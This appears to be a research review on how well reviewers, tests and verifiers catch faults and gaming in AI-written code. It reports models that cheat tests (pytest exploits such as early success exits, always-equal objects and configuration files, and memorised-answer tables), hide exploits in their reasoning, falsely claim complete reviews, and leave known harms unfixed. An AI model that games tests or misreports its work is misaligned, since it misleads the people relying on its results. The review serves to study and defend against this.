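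$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of $\rho = 0.391$ are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding similar judges can't raise that number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone and about 94% expected from independent voting. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

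Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of what was counted as error may be a consistent difference of opinion with the human majority. Whether a program sorts a list correctly is less open to opinion. But *SynthAVE* (2026) reports similarly low numbers for product labels, as does *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) for judgements of which of two answers is better.

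The same calculation applies when one checker scores several answers. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group* (Xin, 2026), a small Qwen model wrote eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics problems, as in training methods that compare answers to the same problem. Rule-based checkers then compared each answer with the known solution. The checkers' errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts gave about as much information about a checker's error rate as 1.7 independent ones.

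Part of the reason is that answers to the same problem tend to take the same form, so a checker that misreads square roots will misjudge most of the eight answers to a problem that involves them. The correlation was 0.69 for answers with square roots and close to zero for answers with units written out. Xin warns that some of the correlation may reflect some problems being harder than others.

| Study | What the checkers judged | Verdicts | Average correlation | Worth in independent verdicts |
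|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Whether one sentence follows from another | 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | Product labels | 21 judge set-ups | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Which of two answers is better | 10 judges | about 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Xin | Mathematics answers | 8 answers, one checker | 0.53 | 1.7 |

None of these figures comes from code review, so they can't serve as estimates for it. But they make the correlation of 0.3 in Han's worked example look reasonable.

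### Why stronger generators' errors are harder to detect

Iyengar found that verifiers accept more of a stronger model's errors, as did Rajput and colleagues. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) investigated why, using 15 models as both generators and verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The verifier and Qwen3-32B belong to the same model family, which may have contributed to the lower rate, but the trend held for nearly all the verifiers.

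The weaker generators often contradicted themselves or made other easy-to-see errors. Stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Classification of the errors by a separate model also showed that easy-to-see errors became rarer as generators improved. Similarly, if a coding agent misreads a requirement and applies that misreading consistently in every function and comment, a reviewer may find no contradiction.

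Zhou and colleagues also saw verifiers solve the problem themselves and compare results. This leads to false rejects on hard problems, where the verifier's own solution is more often wrong. Of the false rejects on hard problems, 39% contained such a mistake. Presumably this comparison also causes false accepts when the verifier and generator arrive at the same wrong answer.

A more capable verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, verification accuracy, averaged over correct and wrong solutions, levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would score 50%. Verification also helped weaker generators more. On one set of fairly easy problems, filtering with GPT-4o reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. An existing reviewer will therefore probably add less when developers switch to a better generator.

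### A fresh context and another provider's model

Sion and April compared a fresh context with a different model on code. They used three small web-style services, one for documents and payments, one for room booking and one for equipment loans. They wrote the first themselves and had two outside models write the others. Each service had a written specification of ten requirements, a correct reference program and a set of seeded faults, 46 in all across the three services. Each fault was a small change to the reference program that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

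The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote each service and tests for it. A verifier then wrote a separate set of tests, first from the specification alone and then after reading the code. In one condition the verifier was the same model in a fresh context, and in another it was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sion and April ran each service five times and counted the seeded faults each set of tests detected.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All 46 faults |
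|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Other provider's model | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The fresh verifier detected 11 of the faults more often than the builder's tests did, and one less often. The two detected the other 34 equally often. One of the faults concerned a key that stops a retried payment from going through twice. The specification ties this key to the user, but the seeded fault tied it to the login session. The builder had implemented the key correctly but never tested it. Its tests missed this fault and a similar one in all five runs, while the fresh verifier detected them in 6 of 10 cases.

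GPT-5.5 detected 13 of the faults less often than the fresh Claude verifier did, and none more often. This is weak evidence against using a different model, because Sion and April compared only one pair and can't separate the effect of changing provider from a difference in ability at writing tests. GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens (70,000 per run against 126,000).

The design was also poorly suited to measuring the main expected advantage of a different model, which is catching errors that the builder and a copy of the builder would share. The builder's programs passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 runs, so there was no misreading for the copy to share. A better test would use programs that the builder got wrong, and would pair each of several builders with each of several verifiers of similar ability.

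For the same reason, the experiment measures how well tests detect faults but provides no direct evidence about gaming. A verifier that detects a misplaced payment key might still miss a lookup table of memorised answers, and the experiment couldn't test this because the builder never wrote such a table.

Since every final program was correct, every blocked release was a false reject. Under a rule that one failing test blocks a release, the fresh verifier blocked 14 of the 15 programs, the other provider's model blocked 4 and the builder's own tests blocked none. Most of these blocks came from a defect in the software that ran the tests. It called every test without arguments, so tests written to run on a list of inputs crashed on any program, including the reference. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. They noticed it only after the builder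 refused to change its code in response to the crashes.

When those tests were run properly, the fresh verifier still blocked 8 programs and the other provider's model blocked none. Detection rose slightly, to 96% and 87% respectively. Only 0.7% of the fresh verifier's tests were wrong about the reference program, but under that rule a single wrong test is enough to stop a release. When every test that the reference program failed was excluded, the fresh verifier still blocked two programs, both over passwords with characters that can't be encoded, a case the specification doesn't cover.

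### Context, model, information and method

Developers who want a more independent verifier can change its context, its model, the information it receives or the method it uses.

Sion and April found direct evidence on code that a fresh context helps, but their fresh verifier also did more work. It used 126,000 tokens per run on top of the building phase, and it was shown up to six small, deliberate changes to the program that its tests had missed, so that it could write tests to catch them. The builder had no such help, and part of the gain may have come from the extra compute. Isolating the effect of context would require giving the builder the same budget and the same help in its original conversation.

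Using different models removes some shared errors but leaves many. The best evidence on code comes from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026). Twelve models, none of them now at the frontier, wrote programs for 224 contest problems, and the researchers simulated majority votes among five programs. Voting among programs from different models achieved 44% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for programs from one model.

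Which inputs a program failed on depended much more on the choice of model than on the prompt. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a second check would be most useful.

Outside code, *SynthAVE* reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By Kohli's formula, any number of judges would be worth at most about 1.9 independent votes if they came from the same family, and about 2.9 if they came from different ones. Zhou and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found verification across families particularly effective.

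Withholding information from the verifier seems to change which problems it finds more than how many. In Sion and April's experiment, a fresh Claude verifier that saw only the specification detected 90.6% of the faults, and one that also saw the code detected 93.7%. But the verifier without the code noticed gaps in the specification that the other missed. In four of five runs, it flagged as unclear whether case-insensitive matching should cover letters outside the basic English alphabet. The verifier with the code never flagged this, perhaps because the code already implemented one answer.

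These studies offer the least evidence for changing the method, for example from reading code to running tests, and doing so doesn't guarantee independence. In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment by Shimeall and Leveson on eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suggest that people who write tests are prone to the same misconceptions as people who write programs. In both launch-interceptor experiments, the researchers found the shared faults because they had a trusted reference program that supplied the right answer for a million inputs. Few developers have such a program, and those who do have less need for an agent to write another.

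## Experiments with self-critique and separate reviewers

A review can improve code for three reasons. Another look may reveal an error that the coder overlooked. The reviewer may have information that the coder lacked, such as a test result. And if the reviewer's objections go back to the coder, the coder gets another attempt, which might succeed even if the objections were useless. Most experiments combine these effects, as when Sion and April gave a fresh verifier both its own context and examples of faults that its tests had missed. The effects are worth separating because a coder that couldn't solve a problem honestly may cheat on the next attempt.

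Early results for self-review were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models rarely corrected their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Developers have since trained models to reason at length and correct themselves before answering. Coding agents can also run their own programs, so their self-reviews now often include outside feedback.

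### Models that learned to cheat their tests

Hu and colleagues tested reviews directly on gamed code. They identified such code by running programs through two evaluators. The ordinary one uses pytest, a common Python testing tool, and they call it leaky because a submission can interfere with it. In one exploit, the program ends the test process with a success code before pytest can record a failure. In another, it returns an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so every comparison with an expected answer succeeds. The third exploit uses a configuration file, which pytest loads automatically, to change failures to passes in the results.

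The strict evaluator calls the submitted function in a separate process, without pytest, and compares the output, as text, with the expected answer. Quitting early then produces no answer, the text of an always-equal object doesn't match, and the configuration file never loads. A program counts as a confirmed hack if it contains an exploit, passes the leaky evaluator and fails the strict one. The researchers read 400 programs that this rule had labelled as hacks and agreed with every label. The rule therefore seems to produce few false positives, though it misses memorised answers.

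Hu and colleagues trained four small open-weight models to cheat at coding. They first trained the models on about 47,000 invented documents that mention the exploits and describe them as misaligned behaviour. After ordinary instruction training, they trained the models on 1,461 hard contest problems and rewarded them for passing the leaky evaluator. All four learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mainly used the configuration file, and Gemma-3-12B mainly ended the test process early. A variant without the documents described the exploits in the prompt instead. Models learned to use the exploits even when the prompt prohibited them, though more slowly.

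Nearly all the hacks from Gemma and Llama, and about 30% of those from the two Qwen models, came with written reasoning that didn't reveal the exploit, even though the reward did not favour concealment. A reviewer that reads a coder's reasoning as well as its code may therefore learn little more about whether it cheated.

### Coders that review their own code

For the review experiments, Hu and colleagues used the cheating Qwen model as a planner. It wrote a natural-language plan for each of 163 new problems, and an unmodified coder implemented the plan. About 72% of the plans included instructions to cheat, nearly always stated openly. The coder had up to 16 attempts per problem, and after a failure both planner and coder saw the test output and could revise their work. Without review, the share of problems on which the coder submitted at least one confirmed hack ranged from 2% for Claude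 Opus 5 to 41% for Llama 3.3 70B.

With self-review, the coder was prompted before each submission to check whether its program would solve the problem for any valid input or only passed the tests by exploiting the grader, and to rewrite the program if it exploited the grader. This reduced confirmed hacks for every coder tested, but most still produced some.

The prompt made the coder look again, but it also included a warning that exploiting the grader was unwanted, which the coder's original instructions had not mentioned. Putting the same warning in those instructions, with no review, would show how much of the improvement came from the warning. These coders also had an easier job than most self-reviewers, because the idea of cheating came from the planner rather than from them.

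Hu and colleagues evaluated only the program left after the review, so their results also don't show whether the coder stopped cheating in its first drafts or kept cheating and cleaned up after the review caught it. A coder that replaced an exploit with memorised answers would still count as having improved.

Self-review may fail even when a model can identify an exploit as a reward hack. Hu and colleagues questioned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat even though its prompt condemned the exploits. It still identified the exploits as reward hacks when asked about a program in general, but was more likely to describe them as ways to prevent cheating when asked about a program it was writing. This resembles the gap Tsui found between correcting one's own mistakes and correcting someone else's. But Hu and colleagues' result comes from one small model whose training had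 rewarded the exploits, so it may not apply to coding models without that training.

### Separate reviewers and the message that the tests passed

A separate reviewer judges work it didn't produce. Hu and colleagues first had reviewers accept or reject submissions without giving the coder feedback. They prompted each reviewer to decide whether a submission was a correct and legitimate solution, without naming any exploits. The reviewers blocked most confirmed hacks. Gabor and colleagues likewise found that a model judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of gaming, and that held-out tests added little.

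In some trials, the reviewer also saw a line correctly stating that all the automated tests had passed. This made most reviewers accept more hacks. Hu and colleagues suggest that the test result makes a hacked program look more credible.

For example, suppose a reviewer reads some code and thinks cheating is twice as likely as an honest solution. It then learns that the code passed its tests, and assumes that honest solutions pass five times as often as bad ones. The odds become 5 to 2 in favour of honesty, and the reviewer accepts the code. The assumption may be reasonable for ordinary bugs, but a working exploit always passes the tests, so a pass is no evidence against one.

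The message therefore makes the reviewer's errors correlate with the test suite's on exactly the programs the reviewer was supposed to catch. Withholding the test result avoids this, but it also removes evidence about ordinary mistakes. Another option is to show the reviewer results from an evaluator that the program can't manipulate.

Reviewers who saw the message also generally accepted hacks from closed-weight coders, such as the Claude and Gemini models, more often than hacks from open-weight ones. The closed-weight models are stronger coders and may surround an exploit with more convincing code, but the experiment didn't test this.

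Hu and colleagues then sent rejections back to the planner and coder, pairing each of 13 models as coder with each of the same 13 as reviewer. A coder had four attempts to write a program that passed the leaky tests. The reviewer then saw the program and the message that it had passed. If the reviewer rejected the program, the planner and coder received its comments and started again, up to a limit of four rejections. Every reviewer reduced the share of problems that ended with a delivered hack, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero across all coders.

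In a loop like this, a coder that keeps submitting hacks has several chances to get one accepted. If the reviewer has an independent 20% chance of accepting each hack, and the coder submits up to four in a row, one gets through 59% of the time. A near-zero share of delivered hacks therefore means either that the reviewer almost never accepted a hack, which would be detection, or that the coder stopped submitting them after a rejection, which would be removal. The share alone doesn't show which happened.

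Even reviewers that accepted no hacks or almost none rejected some genuine solutions. The researchers read every submission that had passed the strict evaluator and kept only the genuine ones to measure the false-reject rate. That rate is a share of submissions, while the false-accept rate is a share of problems on which the coder had cheated at least once, so the two can't be added or compared directly. A false reject does less harm in a loop than at a gate, because in a loop the coder can submit another correct program.

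### Failed attempts followed by cheating

Hu and colleagues also measured the effect of repeated attempts with the leaky evaluator and no reviewer. They showed an unmodified coder several programs written by a cheating model, each of which had passed the tests for a different problem. The coder then wrote a program for a new problem. If the program failed, the coder received the test output and tried again, for up to eight rounds.

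These are some of the results when the coder saw ten programs from the cheating Qwen model:

| Coder | First attempts that were confirmed hacks | Problems with a hack in a later attempt, among those where the first attempt failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% |
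| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |

GPT-5.5 almost never copied the exploit on its first attempt, but it later did so on about a quarter of the problems it had initially failed. Testing only first attempts would not have revealed this.

The two columns have different denominators, however. The first covers all first attempts. The second covers only problems the coder initially failed, which are probably harder, and it counts a hack in any later round. If GPT-5.5 initially failed one problem in ten, its 24.9% would be about 2.5% of all problems. Its rate also varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points.

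The difference in denominators also explains why the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 appears to fall. Most of its first attempts were hacks that passed, so the second column doesn't include those problems. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that feedback made the model more honest.

The planner experiment allows a fairer comparison because it counts every problem, whether the coder has one attempt or sixteen. When the cheating planner's plan was held fixed, extra attempts raised the share of problems with a hack from 4.7% to 15.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 10.0% to 21.5% for Qwen3-235B. Some of this increase is unavoidable, since sixteen attempts give the coder more chances to cheat than one. Letting the planner revise its plan as well raised the rate for Llama 3.3 70B from 22.3% to 40.9%, but made little difference for most closed-weight coders.

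When an unmodified planner replaced the cheating one, the same loops produced almost no hacks, with the highest rate being 1.0%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeated failure alone therefore rarely led these coders to invent one of the three exploits. The risk came from giving them another attempt after they had seen an exploit. These counts would miss any other kind of gaming the coders might have tried.

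### Cheating that spreads from one coder to the next

Coding teams often reuse code that has passed its tests, so a hack that passes can influence later work. Hu and colleagues arranged unmodified coders in chains. Only the first coder saw programs by a cheating model, and each later coder saw passing programs by the coder before it. Across all 163 problems, honest solutions gradually replaced the hacks. On hard problems, which the coder could solve at most half the time on its own, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in one that used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

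The hacks in that chain also became subtler. The original programs, by Gemma, usually consisted of a single command to quit. Later programs placed the command inside normal-looking code, with comments that justified it more often and more persuasively. When Qwen3-235B was shown ten of Gemma's programs, 16% of its own were hacks, compared with 87% when it was shown ten from the sixth coder in the chain.

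The chain had no reviewer, so the coders weren't adapting to a check. More convincing hacks seem to have spread because later coders copied them more readily. So if gaming becomes subtler after a review is added to a system where agents share code, that alone doesn't show that the review caused the change.

Hu and colleagues describe this spread with a formula like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. If a small fraction $x$ of the passing programs from one coder are hacks, the fraction from the next coder is about $\mathcal{R}x$, where

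$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Here $k$ is the number of example programs that each coder sees, $\theta_1$ is the probability that it writes a hack when exactly one example is a hack, and $u_0$ is the probability that it passes the tests when no example is a hack. Cheating spreads from a small start if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and dies out if $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1. A coder that solves more problems honestly has a higher $u_0$, so hacks make up a smaller share of the programs it passes on.

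For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, the estimate of $\mathcal{R}$ was 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the example hack included a justification, and below 1 when it did not.

A reviewer who screens programs before the next coder sees them changes this number to

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{gate}} = \mathcal{R}\cdot\frac{a_H}{a_N}$$

where $a_H$ is the share of hacks that the reviewer accepts and $a_N$ is the share of other passing programs that it accepts. With $\mathcal{R} = 3.4$, a reviewer that accepts 20% of hacks and 90% of other programs brings the number down to about 0.8, and the cheating dies out. If it accepts 20% of hacks but only 60% of other programs, the number is about 1.1 and the cheating still spreads. False rejects can thus help gaming to spread by removing the honest examples that would have diluted it. This calculation assumes that coders don't change their behaviour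 in response to the reviewer.

Comparing several candidate programs helped mainly when they included an honest alternative. In another experiment by Hu and colleagues, one cheating coder and three unmodified ones each wrote a program for the same problem. Another model saw all four programs and their results on the leaky tests, then wrote the final version. If at least one unmodified coder had also passed those tests, fewer than 1% of the final programs were hacks, whichever model wrote them. If none had, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack 23% of the time when the cheating candidate came from Qwen and 43% of the time when it came from Gemma. The rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 34% and 13%, respectively. Many other models, including GPT-5.5, had rates at or near zero even then.

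Extra candidates therefore help least on the hardest problems, where they are least likely to include an honest program that passes. The same test results can also mislead a system that assigns work. When Hu and colleagues asked models to choose a coder for each problem from past results, several chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model.

### Revising the specification itself

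All these reviews take the specification as given and look for faults in the code. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) instead had models revise a faulty specification. The model first writes an answer under the flawed instructions, then explains why that answer is good according to them, which tends to expose the flaw. It then rewrites the instructions in light of the answer and explanation, and writes a new answer under the revised version.

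In the main experiment, which used creative writing, Gallego added a hidden note to the marking guidelines that promised the maximum score to any text containing a particular irrelevant word. Five models used the word in an average of 59% of their first answers, but in 3% after revising the guidelines. Simply telling them not to game the guidelines left the average at about 42%. A separate model judged the revised texts to be at least as good as the first ones.

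Gallego attributes the success to the gamed answer, which gives the model evidence of the guidelines' flaws. The comparison with a simple instruction doesn't establish this, because the instruction left the flawed note in place while the revision deleted it. In a better control, the model would revise the guidelines without first writing and defending a gamed answer.

The evidence on code is thinner. Gallego gave two coding agents, both long superseded, tasks in a modified version of the game *Pokémon Red*. Their configuration file included a note that an internal benchmark measured whether they ended every text with a question. One agent did so in five of the eight tasks and the other in six, but neither did in any task after revising the file. Both solved the tasks before and after the revision, so what it removed was an unwanted habit of style rather than incorrect code that passed tests.

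The method would be riskier with a test suite, because a model allowed to correct faulty tests could also weaken sound ones. Gomez's runs included both correct and incorrect programs submitted with edited tests. If the agent can change the tests, a separate reviewer still has to approve the changes.

### Reviews that never happened

The formulas for repeated checks assume that each reviewer examines the code. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with a benchmark called OverclaimBench. They asked agents based on 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection contained one to four planted defects. The proprietary models could fit any collection into their working context, so they did not need to skip files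 for lack of space.

The researchers checked each agent's action log to see which files it had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely stated that it had read everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the skipped files.

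Agents that skipped files but claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their users knew there was more to check.

Smyth and colleagues also tested what happens when agents look at more of the material. They compared runs in which six models had to delegate part of the work to subagents, which are further copies of the model that each handle a share of the files, with runs in which delegation was prohibited. Each condition had 600 runs. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

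| | Delegation prohibited | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of lines read | 67% | 87% |
| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| ...with a false claim of completeness | 207 | 98 |
| ...with no mention of the gap | 69 | 85 |
| ...with the gap admitted | 66 | 12 |

In the main experiment, agents reported 83% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence, but only 2% of the others. This is fairly direct evidence that agents find more defects when they look at more of the evidence.

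The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user rose from 81% to 94%, but the number of these misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183. The share and number of test edits in Gomez's runs also moved in opposite directions.

Reviews that left a gap unmentioned did increase, from 69 to 85, while false claims of completeness fell by more than half. This fits displacement from explicit false statements to omissions, which are harder to notice. The evidence is weak, because an increase of 16 in 600 runs could be due to chance, and most of it came from one model, Claude Sonnet 5, which went from 0 to 14. Delegation was also a way to organise the work rather than a check on honesty, and a main agent may not know what its subagents skipped.

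An agent can read a file without checking it. In the proof reviews, some agents read a defective step but reported it as the correct step that a standard proof would contain, without noting any change. They also wrote that they had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that these agents recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory. A code reviewer could do the same with a well-known algorithm that contains one unusual error, and another review by the same model might well miss the error too.

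The rates aren't necessarily typical of all reviews. The researchers designed the collections to require thorough reading because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Still, a developer who pays for five reviews can't confirm from the agents' reports alone that all five took place. If all five reviewers skip the same files, they will miss any problems there, however well they judge what they read.

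### Reviewers who notice a problem and leave it

In a team, agents may also read the code, notice a problem and leave it for someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to treat at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, because treating that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on the test data.

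Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate that was on average 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

Adding reviews didn't reliably close this gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried pairing each coder with a reviewer, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. Coders had to revise their work until the reviewer approved it, so they got both criticism and further attempts. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system didn't work any better.

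Combining a written safety specification with a designated safety lead worked most reliably. The lead was a coder who was responsible for the complete program and was allowed to change any file. This combination brought the teams back to about the level of single agents in the sepsis task.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Another model read the records of every run and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, whether any had noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Controlling for testing reduced the gap to 18 points, controlling for noticing the harm reduced it to 17, and controlling for attempted fixes reduced it to 4.

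Most of the reduction came at the last step, which suggests that more looking would not have been enough unless agents also acted on what they found. However, the order in which the researchers added the steps can affect how much each appears to explain, and the model that labelled the runs knew their final scores, which may have influenced its labels. In a second task, a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

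Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, and measured how agents traded safety against cost, not whether they gamed their tests. But some gaming would be equally hard to detect one component at a time. In the runs by Ma and colleagues, the demonstration page worked while the library meant to power it was partly unused or missing. A reviewer responsible only for the page could approve it, and one responsible only for the library might find nothing wrong with the unused code. Someone has to be responsible for checking that the page runs on the library, and for fixing it if it doesn't.

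## Experiments with search guided by tests and learned scorers

A reviewer decides whether to accept a finished program, but in guided search a verifier's scores also decide which programs the agent keeps developing and which one the user receives. Hu and colleagues found that when several candidates were merged, hacks survived mainly if no legitimate candidate had passed the tests. A longer search should produce more legitimate candidates, but it also gives the agent more chances to write a program that games the score, and a search that selects the highest-scoring program will keep it.

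### Thirty systems built from scratch

Zhao and colleagues asked agents to build 30 programs. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines of code, for a parser for the JSON data format, to about 110,000, for an operating-system kernel. Each task had a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. The held-out tests, 93 per task on average, combined these features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The agents knew from the specification that users would combine features. Each task's reference version passes all its tests, so every task is solvable.

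The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with several other models. At each step, the agent edited the code and ran the visible tests. An outer program then chose which version to develop next, using one of three strategies:

- Linear: the agent always continues from the latest version, and the search returns the last one.
- Autoresearch: the agent also works along a single chain, but the search returns the version with the highest visible score.
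- AIDE: the search builds a tree of versions. At each step it picks the most promising one, judged by visible score, and has the agent write a new draft, fix a bug or make an improvement. The agent sees the steps that led to that version but not the other branches.

Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but held-out scores were much lower. The gap was roughly 43 to 48 points for Claude Code under all three strategies. With Codex, AIDE gave the highest held-out score and Autoresearch the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap. Zhao and colleagues suggest that keeping the version with the best visible score can lock in a program that merely fits the tests. That would explain the Codex result but not the OpenCode one, since OpenCode did better with Autoresearch than with AIDE.

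The gap also grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the paper's abstract gives 28). Length is a rough predictor, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Claude Code's average gap of 43 to 48 points is surprisingly high given the 21-point maximum on short tasks. If that average weights all 30 tasks equally, the gap on the 21 longer ones must average more than 50 points.

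### Longer searches

More search did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores. The typical gap, averaged over the middle half of runs, stayed above zero throughout. For Codex and Claude Code, it started fairly small and increased late in the search. The 90th percentile stayed high and often rose. Under Autoresearch, the typical gap was flatter. These curves don't show that longer searches produced worse programs, because the gap can widen while the held-out score improves, as long as the visible score improves faster.

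In one run, though, the search clearly discarded the better program. The task was to write a compiler for the C programming language. Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It also produced a program that only looked up stored answers. Codex had run the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. The program recognised each test program and returned the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE selected it for its higher visible score. A user who had stopped the search earlier would have received a partly working compiler.

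Zhao and colleagues found a similar trend in an earlier study, in which agents sped up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The public score measured each kernel's speed in isolation, and the private score measured how fast a whole model trained with it. The share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. The researchers counted every public gain without a private gain as reward hacking, which is too broad because an honest improvement to a kernel may not speed up training if training spends little time on that kernel.

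They also added self-critique to the search. At random steps, or whenever the public score improved, the model reviewed its work and judged whether it was exploiting the measurement. If so, later prompts included a warning. The table gives the share of runs that counted as hacking, averaged over three models. In the algorithm problems, the public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set.

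| When the model reviewed its work | GPU kernels | Algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of these differences are probably chance, since there's no obvious reason reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. Reviewing after each improvement gave the best result on kernels and the worst on algorithms, which had only ten problems.

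### Gaming or lack of skill

A positive gap can arise without gaming, although Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as reward hacking on the grounds that the held-out tests add no new requirements. A developer can honestly implement every feature and still fail to make them work together. Suppose each feature independently works in 95% of the situations a test might put it in. Tests of single features will then pass 95% of the time and tests that combine five features 77% of the time, a gap of 18 points.

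One of the databases passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table, because the agent had written each feature separately. The researchers say this was not deliberate hacking. When they sorted the programs by type of failure, they found few deliberate exploits and many more poorly connected features and missed edge cases.

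Weaker models had larger gaps, although their visible scores were about the same as those of stronger ones. This is expected if the gap largely measures skill at combining features. It doesn't rule out gaming, since a weaker model may cheat more because it can't do the task honestly.

A compiler from outside the experiment shows more directly that a gap can arise without gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line compiler against a different test suite, so the program could not have been fitted to the benchmark's visible tests. It still passed 97.8% of the visible tests and only 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of the gap came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Of the 299 held-out tests for the compiler task, 61 check for such errors, while the visible tests cover ordinary language features.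 A compiler that handled all valid code and never rejected anything would therefore have a gap of about 20 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to the other test suite, which contained only valid programs. This is a plausible explanation, and it means that the gap can reflect an omission and is a poor measure of gaming.

A small gap doesn't prove that code is good either. Some agents wrote C compilers that did not work at all, and their gap was zero.

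Holding back some extra tests of single features would help separate gaming from lack of skill. A table of memorised answers would fail these tests, while a program that implements each feature but connects them poorly would pass them and fail only the tests that combine features.

### Showing the agent combined tests

If agents fail on combinations only because nothing prompts them to try any, adding combined tests to the visible suite should help. Zhao and colleagues added such tests in two stages, with those in the second stage about as difficult as the held-out tests. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks.

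The database task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points, so its improvement amounts to about three tests. The researchers conclude that richer tests help agents that could solve the task but lack feedback, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to get right. This is difficult to confirm from the gap between visible and held-out scores, because harder visible tests can lower the visible score and shrink the gap even if the program is no better. The held-out score alone would be more informative.

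### Best-of-N with a learned scorer

Tests usually give a pass or a fail, and many candidates may pass them all. A learned scorer, also called a reward model, can rank those candidates for best-of-N selection. Developers train it on examples of better and worse answers so that it can assign a numerical score to a new answer.

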